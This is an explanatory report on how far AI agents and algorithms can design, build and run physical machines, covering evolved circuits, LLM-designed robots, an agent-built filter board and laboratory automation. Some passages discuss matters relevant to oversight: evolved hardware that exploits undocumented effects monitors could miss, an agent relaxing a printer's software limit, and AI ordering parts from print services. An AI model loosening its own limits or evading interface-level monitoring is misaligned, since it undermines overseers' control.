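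Some faults can be corrected without a language model. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Error correction tech boosts the 3D printing of big composite parts* describes a controller for printers as big as a railway wagon. Six thermal cameras around the nozzle measure how fast the plastic cools, and the controller adjusts only the print speed. In a test, researchers deliberately started the printer too slowly, so each layer was about 30% too cool when the next was added. The controller sped up the printer until the temperature was right. The researchers had calibrated the system and positioned the cameras beforehand, but the laboratory expects it to work with any shape and any plastic.

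### Getting the bracket off the plate

When the print is finished, someone waits for the plate to cool, bends it and lifts the bracket off. She breaks away the supports, trims any strings and perhaps drills out the holes for the factory-made screws, since printed holes tend to come out slightly too small. Then she checks that the bracket fits and hangs a weight on it.

All this takes a few minutes, so hardly anyone with one printer would pay to automate it. On a print farm, where a company runs dozens or hundreds of printers, the minutes add up. Some farm printers let the plate cool until the part comes loose, then push it off with the print head. Others print onto a conveyor belt, or have a robot arm that swaps full plates for empty ones.

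Automatic removal makes undetected failures worse. If a part stays stuck, the next print starts on top of it, and an unattended printer can keep doing this all night. Removal therefore works best with the kind of monitoring that Jadhav's team built.

A farm of 100 printers that each make four brackets a day would produce 400 brackets daily. If 26% of prints fail or need attention, as with Prusa's attachment, someone has to step in about 104 times a day. Printers that use a single filament should be less trouble. At a rate of 2%, they would need eight interventions a day, which one person could easily handle along with loading new spools and replacing worn nozzles. That would save a great deal of labour, but the farm would still need someone to run it.

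Fabbaloo's *CMU Researchers Use AI to Autonomously Manage 3D Printing Workflows* (2025) describes another attempt at Carnegie Mellon to put AI in charge of the whole process. According to the article, earlier additions such as spaghetti detection had made the operator's job easier, but an operator was still needed to coordinate all the steps.

### Why metal takes more work

If the shelf had to hold an engine block, the bracket would have to be metal. A common type of industrial metal printer spreads a thin layer of powder, uses a laser to melt a cross-section of the part into it, and repeats this thousands of times. The chamber contains argon or nitrogen, because hot metal reacts with air and some fine metal powders can explode.

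After printing, workers in protective gear clear away the loose powder and sieve it for reuse. The laser has welded the bracket to its base plate, and uneven cooling has left stresses in the metal that can bend the bracket once it is cut free. To prevent this, the workers usually heat the bracket in a furnace before sawing it off the plate. The surface is too rough for a close fit, so a machinist still has to cut the threads and the faces that touch other parts.

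The most serious flaws in a printed part may be hidden inside it. *Driving Toward the Intersection of 3D Printing and Machine Learning* (Carroll, 2018) quotes a Carnegie Mellon researcher who considered such flaws one of the biggest hurdles to using a good-looking part on an aircraft. Manufacturers can check for them with X-ray scans, but only after paying for the print. In All3DP's *New AI Tool Aims To Watch & Fix Your 3D Prints*, Douglas Brion of the University of Cambridge explains that one component can take days or weeks and cost thousands of pounds, and that an error at the start might go unnoticed until the final inspection. His group is developing printers that would detect such errors immediately.

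### Many shapes, few materials

A 3D printer is a general-purpose machine in that it can make a wide variety of shapes. But it makes them from very few materials, and most useful machines need several. An electric motor, for example, combines copper windings, magnets and a steel shaft that turns in bearings. Researchers have printed simple motors in the laboratory, but an Ender 5 Plus can't make the motors that move its own nozzle.

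3D printers are much further from being able to make chips. A chip's smallest features are tens of nanometres across, about ten thousand times finer than the line from an ordinary 0.4-millimetre nozzle, and chips require extremely pure silicon. The RepRap project had to buy its motors and electronics for the same reasons. Prusa still works in a similar way on a larger scale, printing plastic parts for its printers on hundreds of its own machines, buying the motors and electronics, and employing people to put everything together.

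For plastic parts, the evidence mostly supports the optimistic view that every manual step described here is an ordinary engineering problem, and that engineers are solving these problems one at a time. Software already does the slicing, cameras and controllers can correct some faults during the print, and print farms have several ways to clear a plate. Breaking off supports and hanging up a weight are well within a robot arm's physical abilities. Where people still do such jobs, it is often because they cost less than the machine would, so the fact that a step is manual today is poor evidence that it must be done by hand.

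Joining the steps is harder than automating each one. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that existing systems answer questions, monitor prints or diagnose defects, but don't help prepare a particular part for its intended use. *Kinematics-Grounded Agentic AI for Robotic Additive Manufacturing Process Planning* (2026) notes that, for printers that consist of a nozzle on a robot arm, earlier AI systems didn't check whether the arm could follow the planned path. Both papers propose solutions, and there is no obvious reason why these or others shouldn't work.

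Each machine added to automate a printer also needs maintenance. A robot arm that swaps plates can break down, and someone has to clean the cameras. A fully automated printer farm could print brackets for weeks with nobody in the building, as long as the filament lasted and nothing important broke. It would still depend on factories elsewhere for filament and spare motors.

An AI system wouldn't need an automated farm to get a bracket. Online printing services accept a file and post back the finished part, in plastic or metal, and their staff handle the powder and operate the furnace and saw. The staff can refuse an order they recognise as dangerous. Otherwise they make the shape in the customer's file, and they may never learn what the part is for.

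## Circuits, robots and electronics designed by algorithms

People designed the printers and robot arms that AI systems now use, but such machines may not need a human designer. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested this by leaving the design to a search program or, more recently, a language model. Some of the resulting machines work well, and a few work in ways no engineer would have chosen. People nearly always did most of the other work, such as setting the goal and fitting the motors.

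### A circuit that nobody designed

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described a circuit that he had evolved instead of designing. It had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second. It ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that software can rewire by loading a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of the chip with 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The evolutionary loop worked like this:

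1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the output. The more the output differed between the two tones, the higher the score.
3. It made 50 new strings by splicing together pairs of old ones and flipping a few bits at random. Strings with high scores were more likely to become parents, and the best string survived unchanged.
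4. It went back to step 2.

Thompson ran the loop for 5,000 generations. Playing the tones alone took about two weeks (50 strings × 10 tones × 0.5 seconds × 5,000 generations = 1.25 million seconds). In that time the computer tested roughly 250,000 of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings, a number with 542 digits.

By the end, the circuit separated the tones cleanly. This is hard because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to complete a cycle. An engineer would normally add a clock to measure the time, but Thompson hadn't provided one.

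To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a fixed value and checked whether the circuit still worked. Roughly two thirds of them were irrelevant. But a few that mattered had no wired connection through which they could affect the output. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

Engineers normally try to keep such effects out of their circuits. They treat each cell as either on or off, and they use a clock so they can ignore what the voltages do between ticks. These rules leave much of what the silicon can do unused, but they produce circuits that people can understand and that behave the same way on every chip. Thompson's loop selected circuits only by their score, so any property of the silicon that raised the score could become part of the circuit.

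But the circuit depended on one particular piece of silicon. No two chips of the same model are exactly alike, and the manufacturer guarantees only that they behave alike when people use them as intended. Moving the best circuit to a different corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations to recover a perfect score. The circuit also worked properly only over a range of about 10 °C. The scoring had not rewarded it for working on other silicon or at other temperatures. Thompson later evolved circuits on several chips at once, at different temperatures, so that a design had to work on all of them to score well.

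Thompson had chosen the tones, written the scoring rule and supplied the chip, which human engineers had designed. But nobody had to build anything between attempts, so the computer could test a quarter of a million circuits without help.

### An oscillator that turned out to be a radio

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. They used a board of transistors that a computer could connect in different ways through programmable switches. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), they reported that one evolved circuit was amplifying radio signals from nearby computer equipment instead of generating its own wave. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial.

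This counted as a success under the scoring rule because the output looked like the wave Bird and Layzell asked for. But the circuit would have been useless as an oscillator away from the equipment it relied on.

Both experiments suggest that a device can do more than its documented interface describes. Its physical properties determine what it can do, and the interface in the manual is only a simplified description of the device. Nobody had fitted the board with a radio receiver, so a list of its inputs would have left out radio. A safeguard that monitors only the documented inputs and outputs could miss such effects.

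Blind search found these effects by running a great many trials on the actual hardware and scoring each one. Few machines that could do serious harm would allow so many failures. The evolved radio only received signals, and neither experiment shows a program using such effects to send a message out.

### Evolved bodies, built by hand

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack extended the approach to whole robots in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000). Their program could combine bars, joints, motors that changed a bar's length, and artificial neurons to control the motors. It simulated each robot and scored it by how far it moved. After several hundred generations some of the robots could crawl, and Lipson and Pollack chose three to build. Software turned the designs into printable shapes, a 3D printer made the bodies with their joints, and people fitted the motors.

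One of the three crawled about as far as it had in simulation. The other two went less than half as far, partly because their limbs slipped on the real surface.

Simulation is more reliable for antennas, because physicists can calculate radio waves much more accurately than friction. In the early 2000s, a NASA team evolved an antenna for the three small satellites of the Space Technology 5 mission. Each candidate was a short list of instructions for bending and branching a wire, and a simulator calculated how well the resulting antenna would transmit in the required directions. The winning design looked like a badly bent paper clip. When the planned orbit changed, the team evolved a new version in about a month. People made the antennas by hand and tested them, and the satellites flew in 2006.

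David Matthews and colleagues made the search far faster in *Efficient automatic design of robots* (2023). An evolutionary algorithm changes a design at random and keeps whatever works. Their simulator calculated how each small change to the body would affect the distance walked, so the program could improve the whole body at once. It started with a block that couldn't move and designed a walking robot in about ten attempts, which took 26 seconds on a laptop.

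Making the robot took far longer than designing it. The researchers printed a mould, filled it with silicone rubber, waited for it to set and connected air lines to inflate the artificial muscles. The finished robot walked.

### A box of bricks and ten obstacles

Thompson's method would be impractical if someone had to build every candidate. One person building 250,000 robots at 80 minutes each would need 38 years without a break. A designer who relies on people to build each candidate needs a good simulator, or enough engineering knowledge to start with a sensible idea.

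Language models have learned a great deal of engineering from their training text. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested what four models could do with this knowledge: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model worked as an agent that could write code and run simulations. The researchers gave the models a stock of about 3,000 building-brick parts of 132 types, including beams, gears, wheels, chains and ten motors.

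For each task, an agent designed a robot to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope, a seesaw or a gap, at three levels of difficulty. The robots had no sensors, so the agent also programmed each one with a fixed sequence of motor speeds. The agent could run 30 simulations. If none of its designs passed, it got 30 more and could add up to four copies of a 3D-printed part it had designed.

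Nehme and colleagues then built every robot that passed in simulation and tried it on a real course. With four agents and ten obstacles, there were 40 tasks at each level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 39 | 28 | 19 |
| Crossed the real obstacle | 30 | 19 | 8 |
| Crossed after one redesign at most | 37 | 25 | not tried |

A robot got up to three tries on the real course and needed just one success. Even so, only one in five of the hardest tasks produced a working robot.

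When a model had to answer once, without a simulator, it passed at most two of the 30 tasks, so the agents weren't simply recalling designs from memory. But an agent's first idea also mattered. Opus 5.5 passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs, and the agents that tried more ideas did no better. Most of the robots ran on wheels. Others hung from the rope like a cable car or climbed on "whegs", which are wheels with legs instead of a rim.

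A genetic algorithm, the kind of search Thompson used, passed none of the tasks when given the same parts and the same limit of 30 simulations. That is very few for evolution, since Lipson and Pollack's program went through tens of thousands of candidates, and Nehme and colleagues say that theirs wasn't the strongest possible search. With 300 simulations per task, their two search methods together passed three of 20 attempts at the easiest level. These results suggest that language models need far fewer trials, which matters when each real trial takes over an hour to build.

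Designing one robot for several jobs was harder. Each agent also had to design a single robot for all ten level-1 obstacles, and the best of these crossed six on the real courses. The obstacles had conflicting requirements. For example, crossing the rope required a light body that could hang from above, while crossing the bumps required plenty of clearance underneath.

### What the simulator got wrong

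The first version of the simulator used published data about the parts. Fifteen robots passed in simulation, but when people built them, none crossed its obstacle in 44 total tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears slid away from each other.

Opus 5.5 then had to correct the simulator. It asked for measurements, which people made by tilting boards until a brick slid, or hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. One type of pin resisted twisting with a torque of 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the 24.5 used in the simulator. Opus 5.5 also compared videos of the real robots with their simulated runs, and added effects missing from the simulator, such as batteries that weaken under load.

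Of the 86 designs that passed in the new simulator, 57 (66%) crossed the real obstacle. Nehme and colleagues had not used any of these designs to correct the simulator.

At the two easier levels, the agents then received videos of their own robots failing. One robot that Opus 5.5 designed with spoked wheels climbed over some bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction of plastic on the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot failed in the same way. It then designed a robot with whegs (wheel-legs) and a slower, stronger drive, which made it across.

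One round of this reduced failures at those levels from 18 to 5 and raised the share of simulated passes that were repeated in reality from 73% to 93%. The redesigned robots faced the same course on which the agent had just seen its robot fail, so the 93% measures how well agents recover from a known failure. For new designs, the share would presumably be closer to 73%. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between the models mean little.

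The agents' role resembled that of a remote engineer with a team of technicians. Nehme and colleagues set the tasks, supplied the parts, built the courses and made the measurements. They also assembled 135 robots from about 13,000 pieces, repaired the ones that broke, reset the courses, filmed the runs and judged from the videos whether a robot had crossed. They estimate that the building, repairs and testing took 240 hours.

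Some of that work was avoidable. The typical passing robot had 114 pieces and took about 80 minutes to put together. It had 2.6 times as many pieces as the passing design with the fewest pieces for the same task. The tasks didn't reward designs for being easy to build. Nehme and colleagues suggest adding a robot that could build and test the designs, and simpler designs would help it too.

### Designs that look right but don't fit together

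Building bricks have joints that already fit together. A model that designs every part from scratch can produce something that looks like a robot but that nobody can assemble.

In *RobotDesignGPT*, Sontakke, Kumar and Ha (2026) had GPT-4o design 20 robots based on animals, such as a crab, a penguin and a dragonfly. GPT-4o listed the body parts and how they connect, gave each part a simple shape, and compared a picture of the result with a photograph of the animal. People then asked for changes, such as shorter legs, over an average of 2.15 rounds, and sometimes had to point out that parts weren't attached. In a survey, 44 people rated how closely ten of the designs resembled the animals, and the average was 2.93 out of 5.

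Motion-planning software could make the kangaroo hop and the ostrich run on a screen. But the designs didn't specify motor strength or weight distribution, and some knees could bend both ways. Sontakke and colleagues didn't build any of the robots, so the work is evidence about drawing articulated animals more than about making machines.

As part of a project called RoboForge, Li, He and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*. Four OpenAI models each designed a small robot gorilla. The models received a picture of the robot's general shape, two movements it should perform, data on suitable motors and official examples of how to mount them. The examples helped the models work out how motors and screws should connect the parts.

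To find mechanical failures before printing anything, Li and colleagues wrote 23 checks in three groups:

| Checks passed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making and assembling the parts (10) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Strength, weight, screws and cables (6) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Performing the movements (7) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In three of the four designs, some parts ran through each other, such as a forearm that passed through a rear leg. Astra did much better than the other models, but it failed eight checks that they all failed too. These covered details that are easy to overlook until someone assembles the robot, such as whether the parts would still fit after small printing errors, whether a screwdriver could reach the screws, and whether the cables had room to bend.

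Each model produced only one gorilla, so the scores might change with another attempt. Astra also ran the checking programs on all four designs, including its own, but the programs calculated the results, which leaves less room for bias than asking for an opinion.

Li and colleagues corrected the remaining faults by hand, printed the parts and assembled one gorilla with eight bought motors, an external power supply and a connection to a computer. It could walk and wave using policies that an agent had trained in simulation. Because people had fixed the design first, the gorilla doesn't show whether Astra's own version could have been assembled.

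### A circuit board without human hands

Electronics factories have used machines to place components on circuit boards for decades. In *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed a board and then controlled the equipment that built and tested it. A robot arm carried the board between a desktop printer that draws circuits in silver ink, a machine that places components, and a test station.

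A person asked for a notch filter, a circuit that removes one frequency and lets the others through. Opus 5.5 turned this into numbers. The filter should weaken 60-hertz hum from the electricity grid by at least 40 decibels, a factor of 100, and leave frequencies far from 60 hertz nearly unchanged. The agent chose a well-known circuit called a twin-T, in which the blocked frequency depends on a resistance R and a capacitance C:

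f = 1/(2πRC).

With a resistance of 26,400 ohms and a capacitance of 100 nanofarads, the frequency is 60.3 hertz. The board needed four resistors, four capacitors and six gold contacts for testing.

Before using any material, the agent rehearsed all 42 steps in a simulation of the workbench, which it had built from 3D scans and the machines' CAD models. The rehearsal exposed five mistakes. The most serious was in the test plan, which had no measurement between 56 and 68 hertz. The test would have missed the frequency that the filter removes, so even a perfect board would have failed it.

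The real run took 2 hours 39 minutes, and nobody touched the equipment or the software. When the printer failed to recognise a tool, the agent had the arm take the tool off and put it back on. Heating and cooling took 93 minutes, and the arm was in use for only 33.

The finished board weakened the hum by 50.6 decibels, a factor of about 340. But at 1 hertz it lost about 14% of the signal, twice the loss permitted by the agent's own requirements. A board had to pass every check, so it failed overall.

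The agent's explanation holds up to a simple calculation. At 1 hertz, hardly any current flows through the capacitors, and the signal reaches the output through two resistors in a row. If the equipment connected to the output has resistance L, then

share of the signal that remains = L/(L + 2R).

Opus 5.5 estimated from the measurements that L was about 340,000 ohms, far less than it had assumed when designing the board. With this value, the share is 340,000/392,800, or 87%, close to the measured 86%. The agent proposed dividing R by ten and multiplying C by ten, which leaves RC and the blocked frequency unchanged but reduces the loss at 1 hertz to about 2%. The agent drew the new board and rehearsed making it, but Zhou and colleagues do not report building it. The system had therefore designed, built, tested and learned once, and the improvement was still only predicted.

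A single run is also weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt is consistent with a true success rate as low as 21%, by the method that *ManipScope* used.

People had a smaller part in the run than in any of the robot experiments. One person stated the need, read the agent's plan and approved it in a sentence. Someone stood at the arm's emergency stop throughout, as the laboratory's safety rules required. The time of 2 hours 39 minutes does not include the preparation, including the design, the rehearsal and the first slow trials of each new arm movement. Someone stood at the emergency stop during those trials too. The run started with a blank board already in its holder.

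Opus 5.5 also relaxed a software limit that stops the printer from printing on boards that aren't flat enough. It did this before applying the solder paste, because the printed circuit now stood above the surface, and restored the limit afterwards. It had a good reason, and an engineer might have done the same. But an agent that can relax a limit for a good reason can also do so for a bad one, so the limit gives no protection against the agent's own bad decisions. The person at the emergency stop could have halted the arm whatever the agent decided.

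### Borrowed knowledge and bought parts

Some of these designs draw on human knowledge. The twin-T is a textbook circuit, and language models learned about gears and filters from text that people wrote. That doesn't mean people designed these machines, because human engineers learn from other people too. The knowledge is also already in the model, so, as with a pretrained walking policy, nobody has to agree to its use each time. Thompson's circuit is an even clearer example of a design that didn't come from people, because it started from random bits and no textbook describes how it works.

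Dependence on parts is harder to escape because each new machine needs another set. Every robot that moved relied on factory-made equipment, as did the workbench that made the filter. The experiments did not test whether an algorithm could make a motor or a resistor, so they did not improve closure.

Who judges the result also matters. Automatic scoring let Thompson's computer work alone for two weeks, but it has also let a radio pass for an oscillator. Nehme and colleagues watched the videos themselves, a slower method that is much harder to fool. Opus 5.5 wrote the tests for its own circuit board and then judged that the board had failed them. That is encouraging, though the experiment gave it no obvious incentive to pass the board.

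| Experiment | Goal | Components | Design | Assembly | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, tone circuit | People | Factory-made chip | Evolution | Computer loaded the bits | Automatic score |
| Bird and Layzell, oscillator | People | Transistors and switches | Evolution | Computer set the switches | Automatic score, then people |
| Lipson and Pollack, crawling robots | People | Printed bodies, bought motors | Evolution | Printer and people | Simulation, then people |
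| NASA, antenna | People | Wire | Evolution | People | Simulation, then people |
| Matthews and colleagues, walking robot | People | Silicone and air lines | Gradient-based search | People | Simulation, then people |
| Nehme and colleagues, obstacle robots | People | 132 types of brick part, plus printed parts | Language models | People | Simulation, then people |
| Sontakke and colleagues, animal robots | People | Simulated shapes only | GPT-4o, with human corrections | None | People |
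| Li and colleagues, gorilla | People | Printed parts, bought motors | GPT-6 Astra, with human corrections | People | 23 automatic checks, then people |
| Zhou and colleagues, circuit board | A person; the agent set the numbers | Factory-made components, silver ink | Claude Opus 5.5 | Machines that the agent controlled | The agent's own tests |

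## Robots and automated laboratories in daily use

The workbench that made the filter ran for 2 hours 39 minutes, but a factory robot may run for ten years. In that time, somebody has to bring it parts, free it when it jams and replace its worn gears. Companies have a strong incentive to automate these jobs if they can do it cheaply, so the jobs that people still do in 2026 are a fair guide to which ones are hard or expensive to automate.

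| Job | Factories and warehouses | Driverless taxis | Automated laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Managers and engineers | Passengers, within an area the company picks | Scientists |
| Loading | Workers, conveyors and mobile robots | Depot staff, who charge and clean the cars | Technicians |
| Clearing faults | The machine's software, then line workers | The car's software, then remote staff, then a road crew | Software for familiar faults, scientists for the rest |
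| Repair | Technicians | Mechanics | Technicians and the manufacturer's engineers |
| Supervision | Line staff | Remote staff | Scientists |

### Five million robots and an unlit factory

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 354,000 of them in China.

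Growth of 9% means about 413,000 extra robots, so roughly 190,000 of the new robots replaced old ones. IFR assumes an industrial robot lasts about twelve years. On that assumption, if robot production had stopped at the end of 2025, the last of the five million would wear out around 2037.

Many robots also work outside factories. IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026) puts shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Nearly half of these robots move goods, for example around warehouses.

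A few factories run for long periods with nobody inside. In 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc planned a robot-building plant with 100 supervisory staff. Since 2001, it has had a plant near Mount Fuji where robots build other robots. According to press reports from that plant's early years, it made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days, with the lights and heating off. A 30-day run at that rate needs parts for about 1,500 robots, and other factories make many of those parts. The plant also makes a narrow range of products that its engineers know extremely well.

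Unstaffed production is decades old and doesn't require advanced AI. Engineers achieved it by making conditions in the factory predictable, which is expensive and works only while the product stays much the same.

### The humanoid at BMW

Most car factories have aisles, shelves and handles sized for people, according to *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz on humanoids in car plants. Rebuilding such a hall for ordinary automation often costs more than the robots. Humanoid robots are an attempt to avoid that expense, since a robot shaped like a person could in theory walk in and start work.

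Very few humanoid robots are in use so far. About 7,000 were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' first count, reported by Reuters in The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*. Many did no productive work because their buyers were research institutions or companies that wanted data for training AI models. Carmakers had single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of them in a plant.

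The best-documented trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where Figure 02, a robot made by the Californian company Figure, worked for eleven months. It loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts in just over 1,250 hours and contributed to 30,000 cars. It did the same task throughout, in an area that people prepared and supervised, while the workers around it switched between tasks and dealt with anything unusual.

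Centrum.cz divides the parts by the hours and gets just under 72 an hour, but notes that nobody has published a human figure to compare this with. Figure's own account of the trial allows a different comparison. It set a target of 84 seconds for a full cycle of three parts, which is one car's worth:

30,000 cars × 84 seconds = 700 hours.

The robot therefore took almost twice as long as its target implied, though it may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line. The hours come to only about five per working day, roughly what a single robot could work.

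Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placements and no human interventions in a shift. It published those targets but not how many times people intervened. It reported that the forearm was the part that failed most often, and redesigned it for the next model.

That model, Figure 03, has a harder job. It picks jumbled parts out of suppliers' containers and sorts them into trolleys for the assembly line, according to El Balad's *بديل الإنسان.. روبوت BMW البشري يبدأ العمل في مصانع السيارات* (2026), an Egyptian news report. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is expanding its tests at Spartanburg and at Leipzig in Germany. But humans were still faster than such robots that August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Renault, which runs 11,000 conventional robots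 and hopes to have ten humanoids at work by the end of 2026, told the press that human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable.

Homes are harder for robots than factories because nobody prepares them for a robot. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports Figure's test of a newer control model in 30 homes the robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and completed the whole task in 56% of trials. With a version of the model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour, they did so in 9%.

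Some companies use remote workers to do tasks their robots can't yet do alone. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo home robot in 2025, it told customers that an employee wearing a headset might operate the robot for chores it hadn't learned. A visitor watching the robot fold a shirt couldn't tell whether a person was controlling it, so you can't judge how much of the work AI is doing by counting the robots in homes.

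### Who helps a driverless taxi

Driverless taxis show more clearly how people and machines divide the work, because they operate on ordinary streets among people who never agreed to a trial. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest American service. Nobody steers its cars remotely in normal operation. If a car's software can't interpret a situation, such as a lane half closed by traffic cones, it sends a question to a remote human assistant. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and picks an answer or suggests a path, but the software can reject the suggestion.

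In a letter to the US senator Ed Markey in February 2026, Waymo put its fleet at about 3,000 cars and the number of remote assistants on duty at any time at about 70, some of them in the Philippines. These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars get. If every car were on the road and every assistant were always busy helping one car, then

share of driving time with help = 70 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 2.3%.

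If half the fleet were parked, the limit would be 4.7%. The head of Cruise, a rival that has since closed, said in 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4% of the time. Waymo's assistants presumably spend much of a shift waiting, so its cars probably receive help less often than the limit, but its staffing figures alone don't prove that.

A fleet also needs enough remote assistants to handle surges in requests, not just average demand. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars first requested confirmation from a remote assistant, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and cars stood still in the road. If 800 cars sent requests at the same time and each answer took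 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need almost six minutes to answer them all, even if they normally had little to do.

Besides the 70 assistants, other people plug in the cars, wash them, replace damaged sensors and collect cars that can't move. In early 2026 Waymo was paying DoorDash delivery drivers in Atlanta to shut car doors that passengers had left open, because a car won't leave with a door open. Waymo said that later models would have doors that close themselves. Design changes like this will probably eliminate most of the remaining jobs. A cheap motor can close a door, and people had to do it only because the car's designers had assumed a driver would be there.

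### One driver for every instrument

Laboratories have dozens of instruments from different manufacturers, and most of them can't exchange data. In August 2026 Anthropic released a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. It grew out of a collaboration with Janelia, a biology research campus in Virginia.

The main component is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Manufacturers have always supplied drivers, but each driver has its own commands. MHS drivers give every device the same basic commands. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. To warm an incubator to 37 °C, an agent could read 35.2, write 37 and keep reading until the temperature reached 37.

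An agent can't learn how to use a device safely from its commands alone. A robot arm's weight, for example, may appear only in a paper manual, and much of what matters is known only to the machine's user. The user can type such facts into the driver in ordinary language or answer questions from an agent that writes them down. The driver turns these notes into a reference file that lists what the device measures, what a program can change and which limits the driver will enforce.

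For long or fast jobs, the agent can write code that chains the commands together and runs without the agent. Anthropic describes Claude moving a laser slightly, checking a camera image to see where the beam had gone, and repeating this until it understood the controls. Claude then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, moving from direct to programmatic control in the terms used for the robot arms.

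A device with no programming interface can't use MHS, so an AI can't run a centrifuge that has only a dial and a start button unless a person or a robot arm works the controls. Fewer devices are likely to be excluded in the future. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying that many manufacturers are building the interface into new products and that Anthropic is helping others add it to existing ones.

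### Foam at Genentech

The pilots suggest that the time savings are real. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers linked a liquid handler, which moves measured amounts of liquid between containers, to a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. The equipment ran on three computers with incompatible interfaces. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that linking the equipment took eight hours instead of the usual weeks, and that the system then ran drug-dose experiments three times faster than before.

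At the drug company Genentech, Claude ran a standard test of how much protein a sample contains. It tried different speeds for drawing up liquids of different thickness and adjusted them based on the results, which is tedious work for a person. When samples began to foam, bubbles took up space in the pipette that liquid should have filled, so the measurements went wrong. Claude treated the errors as software faults and kept repeating the same command. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) adds that Claude's first response produced more foam. Genentech's researchers had to tell it that the problem was physical.

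A technician at the bench would have seen the bubbles, but Claude received error messages, and most of those in its training text presumably came from software. A camera pointed at the tubes might have helped, though the robot experiments suggest that a model can still draw the wrong conclusion from an image.

### A laser that recovers by itself

The most impressive pilot comes from QuEra, a Boston company that builds quantum computers out of atoms controlled by lasers. Each laser has to stay at an exact frequency. A bump or a temperature change can shift it to a different stable frequency, where it appears to be working normally. An expert then has to return it to the correct frequency, which takes 5 to 10 minutes, plus travel time if it happens at night.

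QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude developed a program that recovers a test laser after a disturbance. Claude proposed a method, tried it on the hardware, examined the result and revised the method, often overnight. The finished program identifies the type of disturbance and runs the matching recovery. It reports success only if the laser has settled and a separate instrument confirms the wavelength.

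The team caused seven kinds of disturbance 100 times each, and the program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Most recoveries took under six seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14 seconds. The program did not report success in any of the five failed trials.

The 99.3% depends on which disturbances the team chose and on giving each kind equal weight. The program had a better test when nobody was trying to disturb the laser, which slipped by itself 43 times over several weeks in a busy laboratory. The program recovered it every time. By the method used in *ManipScope*, 43 successes out of 43 are consistent with a true success rate as low as 92%. This is good evidence, though all of it comes from the company.

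It is less clear how much better this is than the old method. QuEra says its engineers had spent two to three weeks on an earlier recovery script, while Digital Trends says they had spent months. Digital Trends also reports a 58% success rate for that script, but doesn't say whether it was tested on the same seven disturbances.

Claude also tuned the twelve settings that keep the laser steady. It made about 12,500 trial adjustments, and the system reversed any that made the laser lose the frequency. Before the tuning, the laser lost the frequency 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards it ran for about 19 hours without losing it. An independent instrument then showed that Claude's settings had removed a source of noise that an experienced specialist had missed.

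People set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. QuEra's laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing something that only looked right. But the finished recovery program runs without Claude or the specialist, much as a pretrained walking policy runs without the people who trained it.

The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that the pilot covered one subsystem and doesn't demonstrate automatic maintenance of a whole quantum computer. The program can only move controls that already work, so if a mirror cracks, someone has to replace it.

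### When the laboratory judges its own results

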